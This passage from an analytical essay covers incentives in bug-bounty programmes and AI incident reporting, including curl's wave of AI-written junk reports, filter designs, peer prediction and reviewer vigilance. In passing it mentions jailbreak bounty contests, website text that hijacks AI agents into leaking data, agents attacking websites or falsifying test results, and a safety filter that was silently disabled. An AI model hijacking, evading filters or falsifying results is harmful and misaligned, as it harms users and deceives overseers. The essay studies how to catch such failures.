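Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, worked out how far this goes. In their model a researcher spends t hours finding D suspected flaws, of which a share Φ are real, and another v hours checking them. If the bounty is b and an hour is worth W, the researcher gains

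bΦD − W(t + v)

In the paper's model, checking suspected flaws only lowers the researcher's payoff, so the researcher checks none and reports them all. Suppose they have 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real. In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, triage costs 1 per report, and the best bounty is about 2. If the researcher sends all 100, the company gains 200, pays 40 in bounties and 100 for triage, and keeps 60. If the researcher sent only the 20 real ones, they would still earn 40, but the company would keep 140.

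Bug bounty platforms received many invalid reports even before AI could write them. Until HackerOne began tackling the problem in 2015, 54% of its submissions were invalid. AI then removed most of the remaining work of producing a convincing report, but checking one took as long as ever. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes three weeks in early 2026 in which the company's queue grew by 334%, almost entirely from low-quality submissions.

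### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually full figures on the security reports it receives. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and closed it on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In that time it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and researchers earned over $100,000, much of it from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that relies on donations.

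By the start of 2024, curl had received 415 reports, of which it had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and found another 77 to be ordinary bugs. The bad reports were easy to spot at first, but one from 28 December 2023 was an early example of the harder kind that followed. It described a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error. He asked questions, got invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

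curl had confirmed more than 15% of its reports in earlier years. In 2025 it confirmed fewer than 5%. That May, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg said that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent AI-written junk, and that it had yet to see a valid report made with AI help.

In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports and, at the same time, moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code. Reports fell sharply. But GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying.

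The junk reports did not return. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15–16% of them. In the time it had taken in 2025 to receive 100 reports and confirm fewer than five, curl was now receiving about 200 and confirming about 30.

The end of payments, the change of platform and better AI tools could each explain the recovery. The change of platform probably did not improve the quality of reports, because curl returned to HackerOne, where it had received the junk. It may have affected the number of reports, since the lull ended after that return.

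Better tools explain the volume well. When Stenberg informally asked other open-source projects, people from more than 25 of them, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, said they had seen the same trend. It's very unlikely that all of those projects had just stopped paying.

However, paid programmes still received many bad reports after the tools improved. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. These reporters could have used the same tools as those writing to curl. Across HackerOne, submissions rose 76% in the year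 to March 2026 while the valid share stayed at 25%, according to Ars Technica's *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, so invalid reports grew as fast as valid ones.

Paying for reports doesn't by itself cause a flood of them, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose steeply. Node's surge came a little later, with over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. Stenberg does not know why curl suffered more than the others.

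The most likely explanation is that ending payment drove away most people who were guessing, while better tools helped the rest find real flaws. curl changed too much too quickly for anyone to say how much each change contributed.

Curl also struggled with the volume of reports after it stopped paying for them. By about May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were long, detailed and worth reading. The maintainers closed reporting for all of July to rest. They noticed no harm, although they would not have seen an attacker quietly using an unreported flaw. According to Stenberg's *“ignore the slop”* (2026), made-up reports had practically gone by then, and all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the following months involved AI. Since 26 October curl has handled all but its most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can share the work.

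The fund that had paid curl's researchers had the same problem. HackerOne paused it on 27 March, citing the balance between new findings and the capacity to fix them. A body that receives AI incident reports should expect this too, because even with no false alarms it can receive more reports than its staff can act on.

### Making a guess cost something

A receiver that wants to keep paying has to make careless reports less attractive. Laszka and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

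- An accuracy threshold admits only researchers with a high enough share of valid reports.
- A rate limit caps how many reports each researcher can send in a given period.
- A validation reward raises the bounty but deducts something for each invalid report.

In their example, where some researchers are better at checking than others, the best validation reward raised the company's net benefit by 52%, the best accuracy threshold by 31% and the best rate limit by 13%. The validation reward works well because each researcher keeps checking until another check would cost more than the deduction it avoids. Quick checkers therefore check more than slow ones, whereas a threshold demands the same accuracy from both. Rate limits are also easy to set wrongly. If the bounty is low, any of the three policies can drive researchers away.

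These percentages come from invented parameters. The best real figure comes from HackerOne, whose share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25% after it introduced accuracy thresholds and rate limits, but this doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

Accuracy thresholds usually take the form of reputation scores. Node.js required a score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne's measure of past accuracy, as described in its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The project first let newcomers send a few reports, then in February stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne and told them to contact the team on Slack. If every programme did this, newcomers could never earn a score, because they have to submit reports to get one.

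Deposits let newcomers submit reports if they have money. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives the example of a $100 deposit, which a researcher loses for spam or for deliberately exaggerating severity but gets back after an honest mistake. If the prize were $500 and every false report forfeited the deposit, a researcher would need to be about 17% sure a report was right to break even on average. If Cantina returned deposits for honest mistakes but wrongly kept one in ten, the researcher would need to be only about 2% sure. A spammer would still lose $100 almost every time. Researchers have to pay the deposit in a cryptocurrency, which will put some of them off.

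An entry fee is simpler, because the receiver keeps it whether or not the report is true. People have often suggested that curl charge one. Stenberg declined because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Requiring proof shifts work from the reviewer to the reporter. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks for a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. AI has made such demonstrations much easier to produce, and a reviewer can often run one instead of reading pages of argument. But reporters sometimes can't provide proof lawfully. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because proving that the keys worked would have meant attacking someone.

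Bans remove the worst offenders but can also catch unlucky people. In March, Bugcrowd began suspending researchers for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row. Someone whose reports were valid 15% of the time, like curl's average reporter, would have a one-in-five chance of submitting ten invalid ones in a row. Spammers responded to enforcement by opening more accounts, so from May Bugcrowd required proof of identity for its paid programmes.

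The next table shows how each filter would affect someone who submits 500 machine-written guesses as AI incident reports and an ordinary user who reports one real incident they have seen.

| Filter | Sender of 500 guesses | User with one real incident | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | Soon blocked | Blocked from the start | Invalid share on HackerOne fell from 54% to about 25%, together with rate limits |
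| Rate limit | Slowed, unless they open more accounts | Unaffected | As above |
| Deposit | Loses most of the deposits | Has to find the money first | Unknown |
| Entry fee | Pays 500 times | Pays even when right | Unknown |
| Working proof | Has to produce 500 proofs | Often can't make the failure happen again | Unknown |
| Ban | Blocked, unless they open more accounts | Unaffected | Unknown |

Filters can also cost the company more than they save. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that filters burden researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their model, a modest increase in that burden cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. The company has fewer reports to triage, but attackers find more of the serious flaws first. If triage is cheap, the company loses overall, and it loses most if a breach would be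 very expensive. The platform may not notice, because the remaining researchers have fewer rivals and succeed more often, which raises its average success rate.

The model leaves out junk reports, and therefore the main benefit of a filter, but it does lead to a useful test. A filter has certainly helped if it saves more in triage than the harm of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it drives away. Suppose triage costs 1 per report and a breach costs 50. A filter that removes 400 reports and drives away six valid severe ones saves 400 and risks at most 300. If it drives away ten, it risks up to 500, and the company can't be sure the filter helped.

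A receiver can apply different filters to different reporters. Bugcrowd leaves unpaid disclosure programmes open to people who have not proved their identity, and GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. For AI incidents, a rate-limited form that is free to submit would suit users and victims, who seldom report for money. Deposits and reputation scores could apply only to people who want payment.

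### Exaggerated and hoarded flaws

If a program pays more for critical flaws than for minor ones, researchers have a reason to call minor flaws critical. Stenberg writes that researchers practically never understate a problem. Cantina's deposit is one way to discourage exaggeration. Another is GitHub's practice of giving merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings.

Even unpaid reports can be exaggerated. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. Stenberg still thought the reports were high quality, but that they far too readily labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.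 A receiver should therefore set the severity itself and use the reporter's rating only to decide what to read first.

Researchers may also delay reporting a flaw in the hope of earning more. Suppose a flaw would earn $1,000 today, or $5,000 if the researcher could combine it with a second flaw that they have a 10% chance of finding within three months. If nobody else reports the first flaw in that time, waiting earns $1,400 on average, so it is more profitable to wait unless the chance of being beaten is above 29%. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which fewer than 1% of flaws were found by a second person within 90 days, so waiting used to be fairly safe. It is probably less safe now, because researchers who use similar AI tools find similar flaws, and curl gets many detailed duplicate reports.

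The company can reduce hoarding by basing rewards on the worst harm a flaw could plausibly allow, even if the researcher has not demonstrated it. GitHub instead requires researchers to demonstrate impact, which discourages false alarms but gives someone who has found only part of an attack a reason to delay reporting it until they find the rest.

### Bounties for AI behaviour

AI developers have paid for reports of some behavioural failures as well as ordinary security flaws. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past the safeguards on a version of Claude to make it answer a fixed set of questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded and shared $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to make its ChatGPT agent answer ten biological and chemical questions. Contests like these are fairly easy to judge because the model either answers the questions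 or doesn't.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, is broader. It covers, for example, text on a website that hijacks a visitor's agent and makes it leak data, if the attack works at least half the time. Other companies exclude much of this. Google's AI bounty leaves out jailbreaks. GitHub holds users responsible for unexpected output from a language model if they chose to give the model untrusted material.

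These programmes pay for ways to make a model fail, so they would not have rewarded most of the people who uncovered the incidents of 2026. Cable and colleagues, for example, read public scans and found traces of AI agents attacking websites, but they did not make any model fail.

Paying for any incident report would be risky because people could cause incidents themselves. A researcher might build a website that lures AI agents into breaking in, then report the break-in for a reward. A safer rule would pay for evidence of past incidents only if the reporter had no part in them, and for new weaknesses only if the researcher demonstrated them on their own accounts and servers.

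Longpre and Appel, who proposed the centre for passing findings to every affected developer, want companies to accept reports of a much wider range of flaws. Researchers would use a standard form to state which version of a system failed, what happened and how to reproduce it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections for researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research, and the second is a technical one, in which it promises not to close a researcher's account for breaking its usage rules during a test.

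The technical promise matters because an automatic filter can't distinguish someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent from someone who wants to make one. But if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, it can still shut out a critic. The paper therefore suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance.

### When the failure is intermittent and the company is the judge

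Suppose a researcher reports a failure that happens in one run out of 50, and the company runs the same prompt 20 times. The company has a 67% chance of seeing no failure and rejecting a true report. It would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

OpenAI's requirement of a 50% success rate avoids this difficulty by excluding rare failures. That makes sense for attacks, because an unreliable attack is less useful to a criminal, but it makes less sense for harm that happens without an attacker. A product used a million times a day in the way that triggers the 2% failure would fail 20,000 times a day.

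Under a better rule, the researcher would state how many times they ran the prompt and how many runs failed, and would include all the transcripts. Otherwise someone could run a harmless prompt 10,000 times and submit the one strange answer. The company could repeat the test often enough to check the stated rate. Both sides need access to the same version of the model, so the company should keep that version available until it has settled the report.

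The company may also prefer to reject a true report, because doing so saves it the bounty and some embarrassment. It can usually argue that the behaviour was harmless or the prompt unrealistic. A researcher who expects the company to confirm only half of true reports will treat a $1,000 bounty as worth $500, and may sell the story to a newspaper instead.

curl also judges reports about its own work, but outsiders can check its decisions. It publishes rejected reports along with the discussion. It also can't simply ignore a minor vulnerability, because the researcher can appeal to the organisations that run CVE, the public list of known flaws, and somebody else will then add the entry. Stenberg gives this as a reason why curl still handles minor flaws that it would rather dismiss. AI developers could publish their rejections in the same way, with dangerous details removed, and let an outside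 panel rerun the model when a researcher appeals.

### Paying reporters for agreeing with each other

Rerunning a model won't settle every dispute. If a chatbot encouraged a lonely user to stop seeing friends, for example, reviewers would have to judge whether the failure was serious or minor with no correct answer to check against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes peer prediction, which pays each reviewer according to how well their answer predicts another reviewer's.

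Take two reviewers, Ana and Ben, who read the same transcript separately. Suppose 30% of disputed transcripts are serious and each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time. If the transcript looks serious to Ana, there is a 58% chance that it will look serious to Ben. If it looks minor to her, the chance is 26%. The receiver therefore converts her answer into a forecast: "serious" becomes a 58% chance that Ben says "serious", and "minor" becomes 26%. It scores the forecast with the quadratic rule and pays her 10 × (1 − the squared error). If Ben is honest, Ana can expect the following:

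| Ana's impression | Pay if she says "serious" | Pay if she says "minor" |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 7.56 | 6.53 |
| Minor | 7.06 | 8.09 |

She earns about 1 more by telling the truth in both cases, even though nobody ever finds out whether the transcript was serious. If the receiver paid her only for matching Ben, she would have a reason to say "minor" whenever she expected most people to say it.

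The scheme fails if the reviewers collude. Honest reviewers earn 7.89 on average, but if Ana and Ben agree to call everything minor, they earn 9.33 each and don't have to read anything. They might reach this arrangement without talking to each other. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes an online experiment in which many participants settled on uninformative answers when their pay depended on agreement, whereas most were honest when it did not.

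Shared errors are just as damaging. If both reviewers ask the same AI model to assess a transcript, they will repeat its mistakes and still be paid for agreeing. Peer prediction also penalises a reviewer who sees what others miss. Suppose Ana knows enough about psychology to recognise a subtle form of manipulation, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that Ben will notice it. Her expected payment is 6.81 if she says "serious" and 8.85 if she says "minor".

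The receiver could thoroughly investigate a random tenth of the cases and pay reviewers a bonus for answers that prove right. Honest reviewers would be right 80% of the time, and those who called everything minor would be right 70% of the time. The bonus would have to exceed 144 to make honesty pay better than collusion, while a normal review earns about 8. If a flat fee replaced the peer payments, the bonus would only have to be large enough to make reading the cases worth the effort. A receiver that can afford some thorough checks should therefore probably pay reviewers for matching them, and use disagreement between reviewers only to choose which other cases to examine more closely.

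## Keeping the people who watch and review attentive

A reviewer with no reason to lie can still miss a real incident because the last 200 cases were false alarms. Suppose a company logs 10,000 events involving its agents, of which 20 are real incidents. An automated monitor catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 5% of the other events for a person to check. That person then gets 19 true flags and 499 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags are real.

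A monitor that caught all 20 incidents would hardly change this, because the reviewer would still have 499 false flags to read. Cutting the share of harmless events the monitor flags from 5% to 1% would help much more, leaving about 100 false flags and making 16% of all flags real. Fines and bounties can lengthen a queue of reports, but when real incidents are rare, false leads fill the queue even if nobody has a motive to exaggerate.

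In the units used earlier, reading a flag costs 1 and catching an incident saves 50. If the reviewer catches all 19 incidents, the company spends 518 and saves 950. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 55% of them, the company would do better to switch the monitor off.

### Long watches

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

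Researchers disagree about whether tired watchers notice less or only become more reluctant to report what they notice. Klein and Feltmate find that reluctance often grows during a watch, since false alarms tend to fall along with correct detections. Some of the apparent loss of ability may come from tests with too few false alarms to measure ability properly, or from moments when people stopped looking. Klein and Feltmate don't rule out a real loss, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, treat the cause as unresolved.

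The decline is less certain in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, and they got faster. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

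Unlike Mackworth's observers, these specialists chose their own pace and breaks. Earlier field studies gave mixed results. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, cancer detection fell by about 5% and false recalls by 19% over the first 100 mammograms.

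*Take a break*, a study of radiologists reading breast scans for two hours, found that a break made them less tired but did not significantly change their accuracy. A rule that forces flag reviewers to stop every 20 minutes would therefore be hard to justify. Reviewers should be able to stop when they want to, but a manager who needs more incidents caught should probably look first at how rare the incidents are.

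### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures a little like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later experiments found the same result with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

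*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

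*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best workplace test of whether people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers the hospital had missed, so those seven were visible to anyone who expected to see something. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard when they thought a patient's life depended on it.

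Players of a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI reviewer who sees break-ins every month may therefore still miss the first agent that leaves messages for other agents in a software store.

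Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this option missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Many had noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Mind wandering could also be responsible for misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, reached that conclusion from an experiment with 60 people.

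When incidents are rare, it is sensible to be somewhat more cautious about ordering a full check, as the earlier example of odd log entries showed. But nearly 4% of the flags in the opening example are real, which is above the ideal threshold of 2% for a full check, so a reviewer who dismisses one of them only because most flags are false is too cautious.

### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

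Reviewers can expect someone to judge how they handle flags, but people whose main job is something else may stop listening. Devices in adult intensive care units sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, one every 105 seconds, and over 80% of them need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). Nurses who hear this all day may respond late or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

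Most of these alarms may be accurate. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false. A patient's oxygen level can dip and recover within seconds, setting off an accurate alarm that nobody needs to answer. Truthful reports of trivial AI incidents could wear reviewers down in the same way, so a receiver that counts only its false alarms will underestimate the problem.

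The harm from alarm fatigue is harder to measure. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but the total doesn't show how many patients died because staff had stopped reacting to alarms.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because researchers can compare areas with different false alarm records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The areas may also have differed in ways the statistics did not capture, but the result held for several measures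 of the false alarm record.

Simmons and Sutter doubted that forecasters could save lives by warning more freely, because false alarms and shorter notice were about equally harmful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the opposite policy, in which forecasters accept more missed storms in return for fewer false warnings. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false before the deadly 2011 season.

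A body that receives AI incident reports can accept doubtful ones because its own staff check them. But if it forwards them all to hospitals or power companies, engineers there may ignore an important warning. The threshold for alerting outsiders should therefore be higher than the threshold for accepting a report, unless the danger is both immediate and severe.

### Does boredom cause false alarms too?

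A night reviewer who escalates a flag gets a phone call, some company and perhaps the feeling of having done something important. The reviewer gets these rewards whether or not the incident is real, so they effectively reduce C, the fixed burden of reporting. Suppose C is 1, blame for a false alarm is 1, credit for a real one is 3, and the penalty for staying silent about a real one is 5. The reviewer escalates when at least 22% sure the incident is real. If relief from boredom is worth 0.9, the threshold falls to 12%. If it is worth more than 2, the reviewer gains by escalating everything.

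The mammogram data show the opposite pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the recall rate was highest at the start of the working day, at 5%, and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. Specialists raised fewer false alarms as the session went on. Laboratory studies of long watches usually find that false alarms decline over time too.

None of these studies tested whether people raise alarms for excitement or attention, which was the night reviewer's motive. The specialists were busy, with a new case every minute or so, and nobody came to keep Mackworth's observers company when they reported a jump. The motive remains plausible for lonely jobs with little to do.

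Better evidence supports a different way that rare targets lead to false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into two categories. When one category became rarer and nobody told them whether they were right, they began to put items in it that they would have left out before. A reviewer who hasn't seen a break-in for months might start calling ordinary connection errors "attempted intrusions". In most searches for hidden objects, though, removing feedback only stopped people from becoming too cautious.

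A company could test for boredom by assigning flags to shifts at random and comparing quiet nights with busy ones. If reviewers escalate more flags on quiet nights but don't confirm more incidents, boredom is a likely cause. The remedy would be to give reviewers a coworker on the shift or other useful work, because threatening them with blame would also make them hide real incidents.

### The tedium of reporting

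Boredom also affects people who have already noticed an incident and have to fill in a form to report it. Hospital staff often complain that the form is long and that nobody replies to them. In the earlier table, an engineer with confidentiality and no blame for honest mistakes reported at 2.5% certainty, because the effort of filling in the form counted as only 0.2. If a longer form raises that to 1, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the same engineer would not report a 10% chance that an agent broke into another company's server.

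This gets worse when the receiver doesn't reply. An engineer who never hears back may conclude that reports earn no credit and that nobody will mind a missing one. If the engineer then expects no reward, and the expected penalty for not reporting falls from 5 to 2, the threshold for reporting rises from 12.5% to 50%. Banks seldom hear back about their reports either, so they have reason to draw the same conclusion.

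The first form could ask what happened, when, which system was involved and how to reach the reporter. The staff who receive reports can get most other details from the logs or by phoning the reporter, as NASA's analysts phone pilots. This moves work from reporters to staff, which is sensible because the staff are paid to do it.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right made them more likely to overlook rare targets, probably because they kept hearing that nothing had been there. An engineer whose first five reports each get the reply "no incident found" may also come to expect that nothing is wrong. A better reply would give the engineer a reason to report again by explaining what the receiver checked, whether the report was reasonable and what has changed as a result, for example: "The connection was authorised, but the log didn't show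 that, so we have changed the log."

A receiver could measure both effects with little effort. It could give half of its reporters the short form and half the long one, and separately vary whether they get an automatic acknowledgement or a personal reply. After six months, it could compare how many people in each group reported a second time and how many incidents were confirmed. It would count confirmed incidents rather than all reports because a short form may also bring in more trivial ones.

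### Comparing the remedies

Fleck and Mitroff's figures allow a rough comparison of ways to review the 518 flags. People who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of targets when 2% of the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 10% when half did. For each arrangement, the table uses the miss rate measured at the closest target frequency, except that it assumes a reviewer with an undo button misses 10%. The numbers are only illustrative, because looking for a hammer among toys is easier than reading an agent's log.

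| Arrangement | Items people read | Share real or planted | Incidents found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 518 | 4% | 13 |
| One reviewer with an undo button | 518 | 4% | 17 |
| One reviewer, with 36 planted cases added | 554 | 10% | 15 |
| Two reviewers for every flag | 1,036 | 4% | 13 to 17 |
| An AI system removes most false flags first | 118 | 15% | 15 |
| The same, with 82 planted cases added | 200 | 50% | 16 |

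The undo button probably helps only with hasty mistakes, even though it looks like the best option. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that a chance to correct answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. A company should still add the button, because it costs almost nothing.

Two reviewers together find 17 incidents if their mistakes are unrelated and 13 if they miss the same ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found a benefit from double reading and another did not. Because a second human reviewer doubles the workload, adding one seems worthwhile only when the possible harm is severe.

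Two-stage review works if the first stage makes real incidents more common in what people read. In the table, the first stage is an AI system assumed to remove 80% of the false flags and lose 5% of the true ones. Splitting one person's decision into two steps does not make real incidents more common. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first chose the object most like the target and then decided whether it was one. They went back to missing rare targets at the second step.

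**Planted cases** have the longest record in practice. Airport X-ray systems add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, and notify the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, screeners who detect too few of these fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of them.

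Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In one experiment with 32 people, planted cases raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the planted cases included only one kind, they got no better at finding the other. If a company plants only break-ins, its reviewers may therefore get no better at catching agents that falsify their own test results.

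Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a single reader who also saw many planted cases, keeping the workload equal. In the more realistic of their two small experiments, the planted cases increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies tested in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. More false alarms may be acceptable for AI incidents, since a missed incident can cost 50 times as much as an unnecessary check.

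Planted cases must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 airport images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. An AI company can avoid much of this problem by reusing logs from real incidents with new names, dates and addresses. It should reveal that a case was planted as soon as the reviewer escalates it, before anyone warns a supposed victim.

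Small samples make it unfair to rank reviewers by these scores, though managers will want to. If a team misses nine of 36 planted cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 41%. If five reviewers split those cases, each would have seen only about seven.

**Credit for dismissals** matters because most correct decisions are dismissals. If the company rewards only catches, a reviewer can earn credit for all 19 by escalating every flag. If it rewards the share of correct decisions, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it will still be right 96% of the time. A better rule is to require a one-sentence explanation for each dismissal, such as "the address belongs to our own test server", and have a colleague check a random sample against the logs. The reviewer should get credit for a sound explanation even if the flag later turns out to be a real incident.

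Extra pay for rare catches can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards make people less likely to miss rare targets. Some experimenters have instead told people that they missed targets that were never there. According to Caruso and colleagues, exaggerated feedback of this kind made people reading mammograms too ready to see cancer. An employer that did this would also lead its reviewers to distrust everything else it told them.

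The evidence that rotating reviewers keeps accuracy up is weaker, since the mammogram specialists did well in long sessions. Rotation may still help spread dull work fairly. A company that rotates its reviewers should expect more escalations just after each change, because the specialists called back more women for further tests after a long break.

### Reviewing flags on AI activity

Anthropic's published figures show how large the review load can be. After its first search for intrusions missed one, Anthropic widened the search from about 141,000 test runs to about 481 million transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A first filter, which looked for internet addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work, so Claude read them instead.

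AI review can leave people very little to do. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search 133 million conversations with contractors for dangerous biological content. It rated 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, after setting aside deliberate tests of the safeguards, people checked the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

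A reviewer who has just read 62 harmless conversations will expect the next to be harmless too, even though 62 is too few to exhaust anyone. Nobody will read the other 133 million unless the AI system flags them. The company should plant test cases at both stages. Those added before the AI filter show what it misses, and those sent straight to reviewers show whether they are still paying attention. The company can plant many cases before the filter because a model doesn't get bored, although it may make the same mistake every time.

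Planted cases can also reveal faults unrelated to attention. Anthropic had to search the contractor conversations afterwards because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the record of what the filter would have flagged. From May 2025 to April 2026, reviewers received no flags from that system, just as they would have if there had been nothing to report. Planting one dangerous question a week and checking that it reached a reviewer could have revealed the fault in the first week.

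## Finding out how much goes unreported

Planted cases measure how often reviewers miss incidents that reach them. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, a receiver needs a separate record that is kept whether or not anyone reports an incident, such as a patient's chart, a radar track or an AI agent's log. The receiver searches that record for incidents and checks how many of them had already been reported to it.

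Suppose two AI companies report incidents to a regulator, and every report is true. The regulator then reads randomly chosen logs from each company until it has found 20 incidents.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 10 |
| Incidents found in the logs | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, already reported | 16 | 2 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents in all | 50 | 100 |

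Company B sent a quarter as many reports but probably had twice as many incidents. The comparison works only if the regulator chooses the logs. If company B chose them, it could hand over only logs of incidents it had already reported and appear to have reported everything.

### Trigger reviews in hospitals

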